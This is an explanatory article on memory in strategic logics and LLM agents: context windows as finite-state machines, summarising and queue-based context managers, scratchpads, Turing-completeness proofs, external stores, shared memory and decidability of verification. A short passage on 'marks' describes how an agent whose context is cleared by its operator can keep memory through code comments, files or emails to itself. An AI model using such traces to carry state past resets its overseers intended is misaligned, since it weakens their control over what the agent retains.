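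A memoryless rule list can also distinguish states only by their labels, so it must prescribe the same action in two states with the same labels, even if the agent can see the full state. Jamroga and colleagues give a game in which, for this reason, a player using rules can win only if the rules refer to the past. An ordinary memoryless strategy also wins this game, because it assigns actions to the states themselves.

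When agents see only part of the state, the conditions in their rules have to concern what they know. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) describes two robots that must collect parts from two conveyor belts. Both start at the first belt, and a part gets damaged if it arrives at a belt with no robot. Robot 1 knows which belt it is at but cannot see its partner. Robot 2 knows only whether they are at the same belt. In the solution, robot 1 stays put and robot 2 changes belts whenever they are together. The paper gives rules of total size 5 for this and notes that size 4 is too small. Neither robot needs any memory, so a bound on memory states could not express the difference between these sizes.

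One of the two logics from 2009 mentioned earlier combines a window with a simpler limit, which caps the number of decisions in a strategy regardless of how long their descriptions are. With ten states and a window of five, there can be 100,000 different full windows, so an agent limited to 20 decisions could use very little of what it remembers.

### Counterparts in an AI agent

When a context manager drops the oldest messages, an agent can fail in the same way as the Guesser in the shell game. Suppose a user says at the start which of two accounts the agent should pay from, and the agent makes so many tool calls that this message is dropped before the payment is due. The choice of account is a single bit, but whether it stays in context depends on how much text comes after it. The agent may still be able to recover if it has repeated the instruction in its own output, but the windows in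 these logics do not include the agent's output.

A note that the agent rewrites as it goes is closer to a machine with k memory states. A note of 100 characters from a 64-character alphabet has $64^{100} = 2^{600}$ possible contents, and one character is enough to record which account to use. Information stays in the note, however old it is, until the agent leaves it out of a new version. Early versions of Codex replaced old conversations with summaries, which could lose information in the same way.

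The length of a rule list corresponds to the length of a written policy, such as the standing instructions in a prompt. Language models can also write such policies. The number of candidate rule lists grows exponentially with the limit on their size, so Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B propose natural strategies and accepted only those that a model checker certified. They built a dataset of 4,211 instances, each with a game, a coalition, a goal and a size limit, and report an accuracy of 92 per cent.

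Counting symbols works well in those games because the conditions use facts that the model of the game already labels, like "ticket" and "selected". The instruction "if the customer is upset, offer a refund" is just as short, but a language model has to use its billions of parameters to judge whether the customer is upset, and the symbol count does not include those parameters.

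## Is a language model with a fixed context window a finite-state machine?

A language model with a fixed context window is a finite-state machine if the text in the window is all that the agent carries from one step to the next. The vocabulary is finite and the window has a fixed length, so only finitely many texts can appear in it. The model's billions of parameters don't increase that number, because they stay the same while the model runs. But the software around the model may keep text that doesn't fit in the window, and then the agent can have far more memory than the window provides.

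### One memory state for each context

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with a fixed context window is a finite-state machine if it always writes the same token in the same context. The *context* is the sequence of tokens currently in the window. The proof builds a machine with one state for each possible context. When the model writes a token, the oldest token drops out of the window, the new one is added at the end, and the machine moves to the state for the resulting context. The same happens when a token arrives from outside, such as in a tool result.

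An agent may write thousands of tokens between observations, so we have to merge them into a single step to get a strategy with k memory states. The memory state is the context just before an observation arrives. $G$ gives the action the model eventually outputs, and $T$ gives the context it ends up with. This works only if the model eventually stops writing. A deterministic model that returns to an earlier context without receiving new input will repeat the same steps forever, so the software has to cap its output. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the cap is 128,000 tokens.

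A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of N tokens has $V^N$ possible full-length contexts. Shorter contexts add only about 1/V as many. If V is 100,000 and N is 1,000,000, the total is about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$, and recording which context is in the window takes 16.6 million bits.

Published figures for a real model come out slightly higher. The model card Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model with a window of 1,048,576 tokens and a vocabulary of about 160,000. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives the exact vocabulary size from the model's configuration file, 163,840. The number of contexts is therefore

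$$163{,}840^{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 10^{5{,}470{,}000},$$

and one context takes 18.2 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. Kimi K3 also accepts images, which add more contexts but still finitely many.

The number of possible contexts depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, but 500,000 in Anthropic's chat product, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Halving the window halves the number of bits needed to store a context, so the number of possible contexts falls to its square root.

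Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests $V \cdot b^{N-1}$ as a more realistic estimate, where $b$ is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next in ordinary language. If $b$ were 100, Kimi K3 would still have about $10^{2{,}100{,}000}$ contexts. An agent's window also holds things like log files and random identifiers, which are harder to predict than prose.

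Even the plausible contexts may not all count as separate memory states, because many may be Myhill–Nerode equivalent. $V^N$ is therefore an upper limit on k, and k could be much smaller.

A laptop is also a finite-state machine because its memory is finite, but we learn little about what it can do from that fact alone. We learn more about a language model by asking what happens when a task no longer fits in its context window.

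### Why the cache adds no states

Current language models are mostly *transformers*, networks that compute long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token they read. The software stores some of these in a cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. For a million tokens, *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) gives 4.2 megabytes for the numbers that identify the tokens and 147 gigabytes for the cache of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model.

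Even a cache of many gigabytes adds no memory states if the software computes it only from the tokens in the window. The same tokens then produce the same cache, so there can't be more possible caches than possible contexts. The software could delete the cache, recompute it and, apart from rounding errors, get the same next token.

The argument fails if the software drops old text but keeps activations that were computed from it. In all but the lowest layers, a token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so the activations kept for the remaining text may contain information about the dropped text. Two agents with the same visible text could then act differently.

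Some newer models also have layers that don't store separate activations for each token. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers are of a type called Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with such layers, describes each layer as keeping a table of fixed size. For every new token, the layer looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the table, while older information decays. The table adds no states if the software recomputes it from the visible text, but it is additional memory if it carries over when old text drops out. In that case, the agent would still be a finite-state machine, because the table has a fixed size and limited precision, but it could have more than $V^N$ memory states. This complication is recent. Kimi K3's predecessor used ordinary attention in every layer,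 according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

### The transformer, the decoding rule and the context manager

The size of the window determines how much the model can read at one step, but not what becomes of text that doesn't fit. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, therefore model the whole system, which has three parts:

- a transformer $T$ (not the update function above), which gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens in the window;
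- a decoding rule $D$, which picks one token from these probabilities, for instance the likeliest;
- a context manager $C$, which keeps a text $r$, chooses what to put in the window and updates $r$ after each new token.

At the start, $r$ is the whole input, which may be much longer than the window. Each step then goes as follows:

$$w_t = C_w(r_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = D(T(w_t)), \qquad r_{t+1} = C_r(x_{t+1}, r_t).$$

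At each step, the manager fills the window with $w_t$, the model and the decoding rule produce the token $x_{t+1}$, and the manager updates its text. The steps repeat until a stopping condition holds. The model and the decoding rule store nothing between steps, so the manager holds all of the system's memory.

This definition is too broad. If the manager could run Python programs, the system could compute anything a computer can, even with a useless transformer. Cui and colleagues therefore study managers that have only a constant amount of working memory besides the text and can perform only simple operations on the text, such as taking tokens from the front or adding them at the end.

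### Summarising keeps the memory constant

One such manager summarises. When the text has fewer than N − 1 tokens, the model reads all of it and adds a token. Otherwise, the manager gives the model an instruction to summarise, followed by the first N − 1 tokens, and replaces those tokens with the summary. Here is a run with a window of four tokens, one-token summaries and the input "a b c d e f":

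| Text kept by the manager | In the window | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| a b c d e f | instruction, a, b, c | summary 1 |
| summary 1, d, e, f | instruction, summary 1, d, e | summary 2 |
| summary 2, f | summary 2, f | x |
| summary 2, f, x | instruction, summary 2, f, x | summary 3 |

The model reads each part of the input only once, and everything it retains from what it has read fits in the window. Cui and colleagues use this to prove that a Turing machine can reproduce the system with a constant amount of memory, however long the input is. Such a machine is no more powerful than a finite-state machine. The result also holds for longer summaries, up to half the window.

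This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose the system must check whether two documents, each longer than the window, are identical. There are more possible documents of that length than possible contents of the window, so two different documents, x and y, must leave the system with the same text in memory. If the second document is x, the system will give the same answer whether the first was x or y, and one of those answers will be wrong. Cui and colleagues also list recognising palindromes and checking binary addition as impossible for inputs of unlimited length.

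Codex's compaction and the service described in Anthropic's *Compaction* are both of this type. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a version that keeps the last few turns word for word and summarises only the earlier ones. This may preserve more useful detail, but the summary and the recent turns still have to fit in the window together.

A smaller memory can work as well as a larger one in practice. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when the software compacted the context at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with the full window and no compaction. The difference is small, but the agent evidently didn't need most of its 18.2 million bits for those tasks.

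### Appending lets the memory grow with the input

Cui and colleagues' other manager keeps its text as a queue, and the window covers the first N tokens. After each step, the manager adds the model's new token to the back and deletes the token at the front. With a window of two tokens and the input "a b c d", the model first reads "a b" and writes x, which leaves "b c d x". It then reads "b c" and writes y, which leaves "c d x y".

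The queue stays as long as the input. Once the window has moved all the way through it, the model has written a new version of the whole text, which it can then revise again. The system can therefore check whether a log contains equally many logins and logouts, which no finite-state machine can do for logs of every length. On each pass, it copies the log and crosses out one login and one logout, until it runs out of one or the other.

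Cui and colleagues prove that these systems have exactly the power of a deterministic Turing machine with *linear space*, meaning memory proportional to the length of the input. Such a Turing machine can simulate these systems by keeping the queue on its tape. For the converse, the proof relies on an earlier result. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024) showed that rules that look at only two tokens at a time can reproduce any linear-space computation. Cui and colleagues add that a transformer with a two-token window can implement any such rules. Their transformer has a single layer with two *attention heads*, the components that fetch information from tokens in the window. The two heads together identify the pair of tokens, and the rest of the network looks up the right reply.

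The system becomes even more powerful if it can add two tokens for each one it deletes. The queue can then grow without limit, which *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes as necessary for universal computation. The model can still write one token at a time if the manager calls it twice before each deletion, with a different control token at the front of the window for each call.

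| What the manager does | Memory for an input of n tokens | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises what the model has read | at most N tokens | at most a finite-state machine |
| Adds one token, deletes one | n tokens | a linear-space Turing machine |
| Adds up to two tokens, deletes one | no fixed limit | any Turing machine |

The same transformer could be part of all three systems. This doesn't contradict the theorem that a model with a finite window is a finite-state machine, because the theorem applies only to agents with no memory outside the window, and the queue is such a memory. If the window holds two tokens and the queue a million, the system can be in about $V^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different situations, although the model can receive only $V^2$ different contexts. The number of situations is finite for every input length, but no single k is large enough for all lengths.

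"Sliding window" is a misleading name for this queue, because it usually means something weaker. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* mentions chat programs with a rolling window, which drop the oldest text to make room for the newest. The dropped text is lost, so the agent has no memory outside the window and is a finite-state machine. In Cui and colleagues' system, the window starts at the oldest text, and the software stores the rest until the model reaches it. They present sliding windows as common in deployed systems, but their linear-space result applies only if the software keeps the text that the model has yet to read.

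For an agent that keeps receiving observations, such a queue would grow with the history, so no fixed k would be enough. The agent would also be very slow, because it would have to work through the whole backlog before reaching its latest observation. Real agents more often keep old text in files or databases and look up what they need.

### Copying a fact forward

Even without a queue, an agent that can reread its own output has an advantage over one with n-bounded recall. For example, if it has to remember which of two accounts to pay from, it can write the account down and copy the note whenever the latest copy is about to drop out of the context window.

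A window of two tokens is enough for this. In the following run, the model reads its last note and the new observation, then writes a new note:

| New observation | In the window | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| tool result | "unknown", tool result | "unknown" |
| "use account B" | "unknown", "use account B" | "B" |
| tool result | "B", tool result | "B" |
| tool result | "B", tool result | "B" |

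A million more tool results would make no difference. Viriyasuthee proves that a model with a two-token window can imitate any finite-state machine in this way, using one vocabulary token for each of the machine's states. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary table of replies, which a real transformer might not be able to match, but Cui and colleagues' result about two-token windows shows that one can. A transformer with a two-token window and a large enough vocabulary can therefore carry out any k-memory strategy if each note also names the next action. Some of these strategies are impossible with n-bounded recall for any n.

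The windows in the logics of bounded recall could also include the agent's actions, but that might not help. For example, a robot that can only push or wait can't use its actions as notes without moving the carriage. A scratchpad lets the agent write notes without affecting the game.

The method works only if the model copies the note before N further tokens arrive, and a single tool result longer than the window could push the note out first. The software also has to leave the note where the model can see it. In Moonshot AI's example for Kimi K3, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning but gives the user only the first three. When the user asks for the other two, the model can name them only if the software has sent the earlier reasoning back to it. Kimi K3 always needs its past reasoning sent back, because Moonshot AI trained it with that reasoning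 in view.

### The scratchpad as rewritable memory

A model that can only add text can still use the window as memory that it rewrites. It never changes an old token, but it can write an updated copy and let the original drop out. A counter shows how this works. Suppose the window holds five tokens: a marker # and four binary digits, with the lowest digit first. The number 3 is then "# 1 1 0 0". To add 1, the model goes through the digits one by one, and stores the carry as part of each token it writes:

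| Oldest token | Carry in newest token | Model writes | New carry | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | # | 1 | 1 1 0 0 # |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 0 0 # 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 # 0 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 # 0 0 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | # 0 0 1 0 |

The window now contains the number 4. At each step the model needs only the oldest token and the carry in the newest one. Four binary digits can count from 0 to 15, and twenty are enough to wait for a million rounds.

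Li and Wang (2025) generalise this from counters to all computations in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They use a *Post machine*, which has a finite set of states and a queue, and can compute anything a Turing machine can. The context window serves as the queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the back. The newest token also records the machine's state. One attention head fetches the oldest symbol, and the next part of the network computes the new symbol and state. The number of parameters and their precision stay the same however long the input is.

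Their theorem compares two classes of yes-or-no problems. SPACE[s(n)] contains those that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n), where n is the length of the input. WINDOW[s(n)] contains those that a transformer of fixed size can solve with a window proportional to s(n) and as much reasoning as it likes. Li and Wang prove that

$$\mathrm{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathrm{SPACE}[s(n)] \quad \text{whenever } s(n) \ge n.$$

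The condition means that the whole input fits in the window. A Turing machine can do whatever the transformer can, because it can store the current window and calculate each new token. The proof of the converse uses the Post machine. It follows that transformers with windows of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Most earlier constructions needed a window long enough for the whole computation, because nothing ever dropped out of it. In Li and Wang's construction, the window has to hold only what the computation needs to store at any one time. The disadvantage is that it can produce a lot of text, because changing one memory cell can require copying the whole memory. A computation of t steps with s cells can therefore take about t · s tokens, which is about a billion tokens for a million steps with a thousand cells.

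Later that year, Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, removed most of this slowdown. They spread the memory over several queues of increasing size, with each attention head attending only a fixed distance back. Data in current use stays in the small queues, which cycle quickly, and the large queues are needed only occasionally. For a Turing machine with k tapes, each step then takes about $s^{6k/K}$ tokens, where K is the total number of attention heads across all layers. Li and Wang put K between 1,000 and 10,000 for modern models. With K = 6,000 and two tapes, the exponent is 0.002, so a memory of s = 1,000,000 cells slows the computation by a factor of only 1.03, apart from constants.

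Both papers concern what a transformer could do with ideal parameters. Li and Wang leave open whether ordinary training would ever find them.

### One model or a family of them

In the theorem about windows and space, the window can grow with the input, but a deployed model's window has a fixed maximum length N. Inputs longer than N don't fit, and the model has only a constant amount of memory. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Kimi K3, with its window of about a million tokens, is a universal computer.

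Cui and colleagues object that many papers that call transformers Turing-complete describe a family of models rather than a single model, because they use a longer window or more precise numbers for longer inputs. Cui and colleagues compare this to Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that each accept inputs of one fixed length. For any problem that a computer can solve, there is a suitable circuit for each input length, but that doesn't make any one circuit universal.

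This objection applies less to Li and Wang's result than to most, because the same trained parameters work for every length. The only change is to the *positional encoding*, which represents how far back each token is. But the encoding has to be set in advance for a particular amount of memory, so someone must still modify the system when a task needs more.

The theorem is more useful for estimating how much memory a longer window adds. Doubling the window length N doubles the number of bits and squares the number of possible contexts. If a task needs ten million bits of memory, a model with a thousand-token window can't do it without outside help, however long it reasons.

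### What sampling changes

Viriyasuthee's theorem leaves out randomness, which deployed models usually use when picking tokens. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Users can't always choose zero; AWS, for example, accepts only 1.0 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI also used 1.0 for its published tests of Kimi K3.

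When the model samples its output, the number of contexts stays the same, but a context no longer determines the next one. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show that such a model is equivalent to a Markov chain with on the order of $V^N$ states. A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The agent is therefore still a finite-state machine, but its transitions are random, unlike those of the deterministic machines in Vester's logic.

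For some questions the probabilities don't matter. Cui and colleagues suggest treating every token the model might draw as a possible next step. A summarising system can then still recognise only what a finite automaton can. If the software draws its random numbers from a generator with a fixed seed, the system is deterministic again. The generator's state becomes part of the memory, but it is tiny next to 18.2 million bits.

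Sampling can limit how long an agent keeps a fact by copying it forward. If every token always has some chance of being drawn, however small, the model will eventually fill the window with other text and lose the fact, though this could take an extremely long time. If one copy in a thousand goes wrong and the agent never notices, the fact has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand copies. An agent with a million-token window that copies only when it must would go through about a billion tokens in that time. Some services let users exclude the least likely tokens from the draw. For Claude Fable 5, AWS allows them to exclude up to 1 per cent of the total probability, which could reduce the chance of a wrong copy to zero.

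## What changes when an agent can write to files, databases or its surroundings?

An agent that can write to a file can record a fact once and read it a million steps later, instead of repeatedly copying it forward to keep it in the context window. It can also store more text than the window holds, so the window no longer limits how many memory states the agent has. What the agent can do then depends on how much the external store holds and how the agent accesses it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes their memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading.

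### Classifying agents by their memory

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Just Automata?*, classify agents by what they keep from one step to the next. A revised version from January 2026 does this in terms of *traces*, the sequences of interactions that an agent has some chance of producing:

| What the agent keeps between steps | Set of possible traces | Matching machine |
|---|---|---|
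| A bounded amount of memory | regular | finite automaton |
| A stack of unfinished subtasks | context-free | pushdown automaton |
| Unbounded memory it can read and rewrite | recursively enumerable | Turing machine |

A set is *regular* if a finite automaton can recognise its members. A *pushdown automaton* also has a stack, from which it can remove only the item it added last. In an example from Koohestani and colleagues, an agent that has to launch a product splits the job into design, development and testing, and then splits development into writing code and running unit tests. After each subtask, it uses the stack to return to the task that called for it. A finite automaton can do the same only if the number of levels is limited. With five kinds of task and at most ten levels, for example, about 12 million stacks are possible, and a finite automaton can have a state for each.

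A set is *recursively enumerable* if a program can list all its members, even if no program can always tell when something is not a member. The example here is a research agent that saves what it finds on the web to a file, rereads the file and keeps revising its report.

The first row of the table holds only if the finite state encodes everything that can have a lasting influence on the agent's behaviour. A log file that the model sometimes rereads would break this condition, and so would a context window that grows beyond the size the designer assumed. The second row similarly requires that nothing outside the stack and the finite state affect the agent's decisions. Tool calls can contain arbitrary text, so the designer has to cap their length or group them into finitely many types. The classification leaves out the tools' computing power, but a tool that keeps data between calls can act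 as memory, and the designer would have to count it.

Designers can't take these conditions for granted. In older, hand-built systems such as Soar, the architecture kept rules, facts and records of events apart. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that in agents built on language models, all three are often text entries in the same store and differ only in a tag. Nothing in the running software prevents one from corrupting another.

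The original version, from October 2025, made stronger claims. It asserted a formal equivalence between types of agent and types of automaton, and assigned well-known products and designs to classes by name. Its basic model was deterministic, with probabilities as an extension. The January version includes probabilities in the basic model and states the restrictions on memory in the theorems.

This is an improvement, because the original proofs show very little. They prove that a "regular agent" is equivalent to a finite automaton, but a regular agent is defined as a finite automaton with its parts renamed. The difficult part is showing that a real agent fits the definition.

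### When retrieval adds computing power

Viriyasuthee reaches a similar classification by modelling agents that work through a tree of tasks. The agent can see the current task and a limited number of its neighbours. It can open a subtask, or finish the current task and return to the one above, but it can't revise finished tasks. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, the agent is exactly as powerful as a deterministic pushdown automaton, however deep the tree gets.

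Ordinary retrieval doesn't change this. In a typical system, the agent writes a query based on the text in its window, and the software returns matching records. Only finitely many different queries are short enough to fit in the window, so a finite memory could hold the current answer to every one of them, even if the store keeps growing.

The agent gains full computing power if the queries are *stateful*, meaning the software tracks the agent's place in the store. In Viriyasuthee's construction, the software numbers each subtask one higher than the task above it. When the agent asks for a record, the software returns the latest one with the current number. The numbers can grow without limit because the agent never has to read or write them.

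The agent can then imitate a Turing machine. It moves right along the tape by opening a subtask and left by finishing one, and it retrieves the symbol last stored at each position. Stored records don't change, but retrieving only the latest one for a position has the same effect as overwriting.

A document viewer with a "next page" button works in a similar way. By pressing the button repeatedly, the agent can reach any page of an endless document, whereas an agent that has to type the page number can reach only pages whose numbers fit in its window. This limit hardly matters in practice, because 30 digits can number more pages than any existing store could hold.

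More practically, retrieval saves the agent from repeating work. Suppose there are 20 tasks, each needing the results of all the earlier ones. An agent that can look up old results makes 190 look-ups. If it can't, and has no room to carry the results along, it needs at least $2^{19}$ = 524,288 operations, by Viriyasuthee's lower bound.

The two classifications disagree about ReAct, a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Koohestani and colleagues' October version places it at the level of a Turing machine because they assume an unlimited scratchpad that the agent can rewrite. Viriyasuthee places it lower, at the level of a deterministic pushdown automaton, because he or she assumes the agent finishes one subtask after another and never rewrites its history. If everything has to fit in a fixed context window, a ReAct agent is only a finite-state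 machine. The name of a design therefore doesn't determine its class. Viriyasuthee also assumes a deterministic model, which Koohestani and colleagues' January version does not.

A longer window would not fully replace a store. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no fixed-precision transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if they all fit in its window. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different values, but a fixed-precision transformer cannot distinguish them all, because the numbers that encode a token's position eventually repeat and very small attention weights get rounded to zero.

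The same kind of transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it runs in a loop with an unlimited store. In each round, the model first determines whether to continue. A simple tool then fetches the data needed for the next step from the store, the model computes that step, and another tool writes the result back.

Qiao and colleagues also tested such a loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The language model GLM4.5-air got 73 per cent right when it answered in one go, and 83 per cent when it did one operation at a time and stored each result. On expressions with 30 operators, the loop scored 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because a mistake in any round makes the final answer wrong. An expression with 30 operators easily fits in the context window, so the gain probably came from splitting up the work and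 not from having more memory.

### Every disk is finite

One could reply that every disk is finite, so every agent is a finite-state machine after all. This is true, and Koohestani and colleagues accept that a storage quota has this effect. But a disk of one terabyte holds 8 trillion bits, so it has

$$2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

possible contents. It holds about 440,000 times as many bits as Kimi K3's context window.

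Such a bound implies almost nothing about what the agent will do. For example, a deterministic finite-state machine that receives no new input must eventually repeat itself, but a 100-bit counter, which takes up 13 bytes of disk, can run for $2^{100}$ steps first. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

The memory bound may not be fixed, because an agent with cloud storage can often get more space when it runs out. The closest match in Vester's logic is then finite memory with no upper limit on k.

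A bound is more useful if the designer restricts what the store can contain. Suppose an agent that handles orders keeps only the order's status, which has five possible values, and whether the customer has confirmed their identity. If the software clears everything else between steps, the agent has ten memory states. Koohestani and colleagues recommend this kind of "right-sizing", which means choosing the weakest memory that is enough for the task.

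### Moving memory from the strategy into the game

A modeller can treat the store as part of the agent or as part of the world. To move k memory states into the world, we add a private variable $m$ with k values to the game. Each state of the new game is a pair $(s, m)$, where $s$ is a state of the old one. The agent observes $m$ along with its usual observation $o$. At each step it chooses an ordinary action $a$, which affects $s$ as before, and a new value $m'$ for the variable.

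A memoryless strategy for the new game assigns a pair $(a, m')$ to every pair $(o, m)$. This is the same information as the output and update functions of a machine with k memory states:

$$f(o, m) = (a, m') \quad \text{with} \quad a = G(m, o), \quad m' = T(m, o).$$

In the waiting game, the agent had to wait twice and then go, and needed two memory states, A and B. With the variable added to the game, a memoryless strategy wins:

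| Observation | Variable | Action | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | wait | A |
| inside | A | wait | B |
| inside | B | go | B |

If the old game has b observations and c actions, the new one has kb observations and kc actions, so it has $(kc)^{kb}$ memoryless strategies, which is also the number of k-state machines from the first section.

In this construction, no other agent may see or change the variable, and we should test the formula only from states in which every variable has its initial value. Each member of a coalition needs its own variable, and each variable multiplies the number of states by k, so three agents with ten memory states each make the game a thousand times larger.

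The agent must also be able to write without using up a turn. In one design in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, changing a bit is a separate action, so updating the memory may take several steps. In the waiting game, an agent that had to use one of the first three rounds to write would lose.

This method is standard. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) mentions in passing that bounded memory reduces to no memory. Researchers also use the method for a single agent that sees only part of a world with chance events. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) enlarges the model by pairing every state of the world with each of k memory states. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) states that a controller with k memory states can achieve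 a goal exactly when a memoryless controller can achieve it in the enlarged model. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025), the software enlarges the model in a preprocessing step and then has to search only for memoryless controllers.

An agent may not learn a good strategy even when one exists. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an agent that has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down. The agent can turn off the force by pressing a button, but it can't see whether the force is on. One bit of memory is enough to record this, but two standard learning algorithms failed to use the bit reliably. One problem is that the agent can write "off" before pressing the button and then act on that false record.

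The agents did better with a memory that could store only real observations. This memory holds the last few observations the agent chose to save. It resembles n-bounded recall, except that an old observation stays until the agent saves enough new ones to push it out.

### Marks and dates

An agent modelled as memoryless may still be able to remember if it can leave a mark in its surroundings that it will observe later. For example, a coding agent whose operator clears its context every evening can find its own comments in the code the next morning. Other agents could rename a folder, add a calendar entry or email themselves.

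An analysis of memoryless strategies already covers what the agent can do with the code and the comments if the game includes them. If the modeller leaves them out, the analysis may wrongly conclude that the agent can't do something. The comments are less dependable than a private variable because other people and programs can delete or forge them.

A date in the agent's observations can also replace memory. In the waiting game, an agent that sees the round number can wait in rounds 1 and 2 and go in round 3 without using any memory states to count. If it sees only the hour of the day, the clock works like a 24-state counter that the agent can't reset.

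But an agent can't learn what happened earlier from the date alone. In the shell game, the Guesser sees the ball once and has to point to it after a long wait. The Guesser can use a clock to know when to point, but to know where, it would have to leave a mark on the table.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) studied such marks in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page before closing a book. Seeing the folded page later guarantees that she once saw it unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can leave at least one observation out of that history without losing information about what it will observe next.

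In one set of experiments, agents had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid and could react only to what they currently saw. When the shortest path was visible, agents with 16 learned weights per action earned more reward than agents with 64 weights and no path. This is weak evidence about memory, because the experimenters drew the path, and it marked the route to the goal rather than where the agents had been. Fixed landmarks also helped in some cases.

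In a further, more relevant experiment, the agents left a trail that slowly faded, and they got no reward for leaving it. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as agents with more weights and no trail. The effect was statistically significant only at this size, out of the five tested. The experiment also measured memory by the number of learned weights, so it doesn't show how many memory states a trail can replace. But it does suggest that an agent can come to rely on its own traces without anyone intending it to.

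### Several copies, one store

Companies often run many copies of the same model. If each copy has its own memory, the copies are like members of a coalition in Vester's logic, where no member can read another's memory. A shared store lets them pool what they have seen.

The robot from the first section has to wait at position 0 and push at position 2 to keep the carriage away from position 1 despite an opponent, but positions 0 and 2 look the same to it. An assistant that can't push but can feel the texture could help, because the texture is different at position 2. If the assistant writes the texture to a shared file before the robot acts, the robot always knows where the carriage is and can carry out its plan.

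If the note arrives one round late, the plan fails again. Suppose the robot waits at position 0 and then learns that the carriage was there a round ago. The robot still can't tell whether the opponent has since pushed the carriage to position 2. Treating the copies as a single agent with all their observations therefore assumes that they share everything immediately. Berthon and colleagues list such sharing within a coalition among the assumptions that make verification decidable.

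A shared store also changes what a memory bound means. Ten copies of an agent with one private bit each have 1,024 joint memory states, but each copy can react only to its own bit. If the ten bits are in a shared file, every copy can react to all 1,024 combinations. The total storage is the same, but a limit of two memory states per copy would no longer describe what the copies can do.

Koohestani and colleagues make a similar distinction for computing power. A group of finite-state agents with separate memories is a larger finite-state machine. If the agents share an unlimited store, the group can be as powerful as a Turing machine, however simple each agent is. This assumes that each read or write finishes before the next one begins. Otherwise, two agents might read the same counter, each add one and write back the same number, and one update would be lost.

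If copies with separate memories are deterministic and start out identical, they do the same things as long as they see the same things. Two such copies could never move the carriage, because it stays put whenever both push or both wait. The coalition formula would still be true, since it allows each member a different strategy. A shared file that the copies open one at a time would solve the problem, because the first could write that it will push, and the second could read this and wait.

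## Does a bound on memory make verification decidable?

A fixed bound on memory makes verification decidable, even for a coalition whose members see different parts of the state and cannot share what they see. If each member's memory must be finite but can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, just as with perfect recall. These results are for games without probabilities, and random strategies or chance events change some of them.

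Vester gives the cost of model checking for each level of memory. Each decidable problem is complete for the class shown, and the undecidable ones need at least three agents:

| What agents see | Coalition's memory | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| full state | none | P | PSPACE |
| full state | k states | P | PSPACE |
| full state | finite | P | 2EXPTIME |
| full state | perfect recall | P | 2EXPTIME |
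| part of the state | none | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| part of the state | k states | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| part of the state | finite | undecidable | undecidable |
| part of the state | perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

By this measure, k-memory strategies cost no more than memoryless ones, although they can win many more games.

When agents see the full state, verifying ATL goals stays in P because extra memory doesn't help them. For ATL*, bounding memory makes verification easier than with unlimited memory. Strategies for ATL* goals may need doubly exponentially many memory states, and an algorithm for finite memory has to cover them. An algorithm for k-memory strategies only has to cover those with at most k states, so it returns "no" whenever the coalition needs more.

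### Guess the machines, then check them

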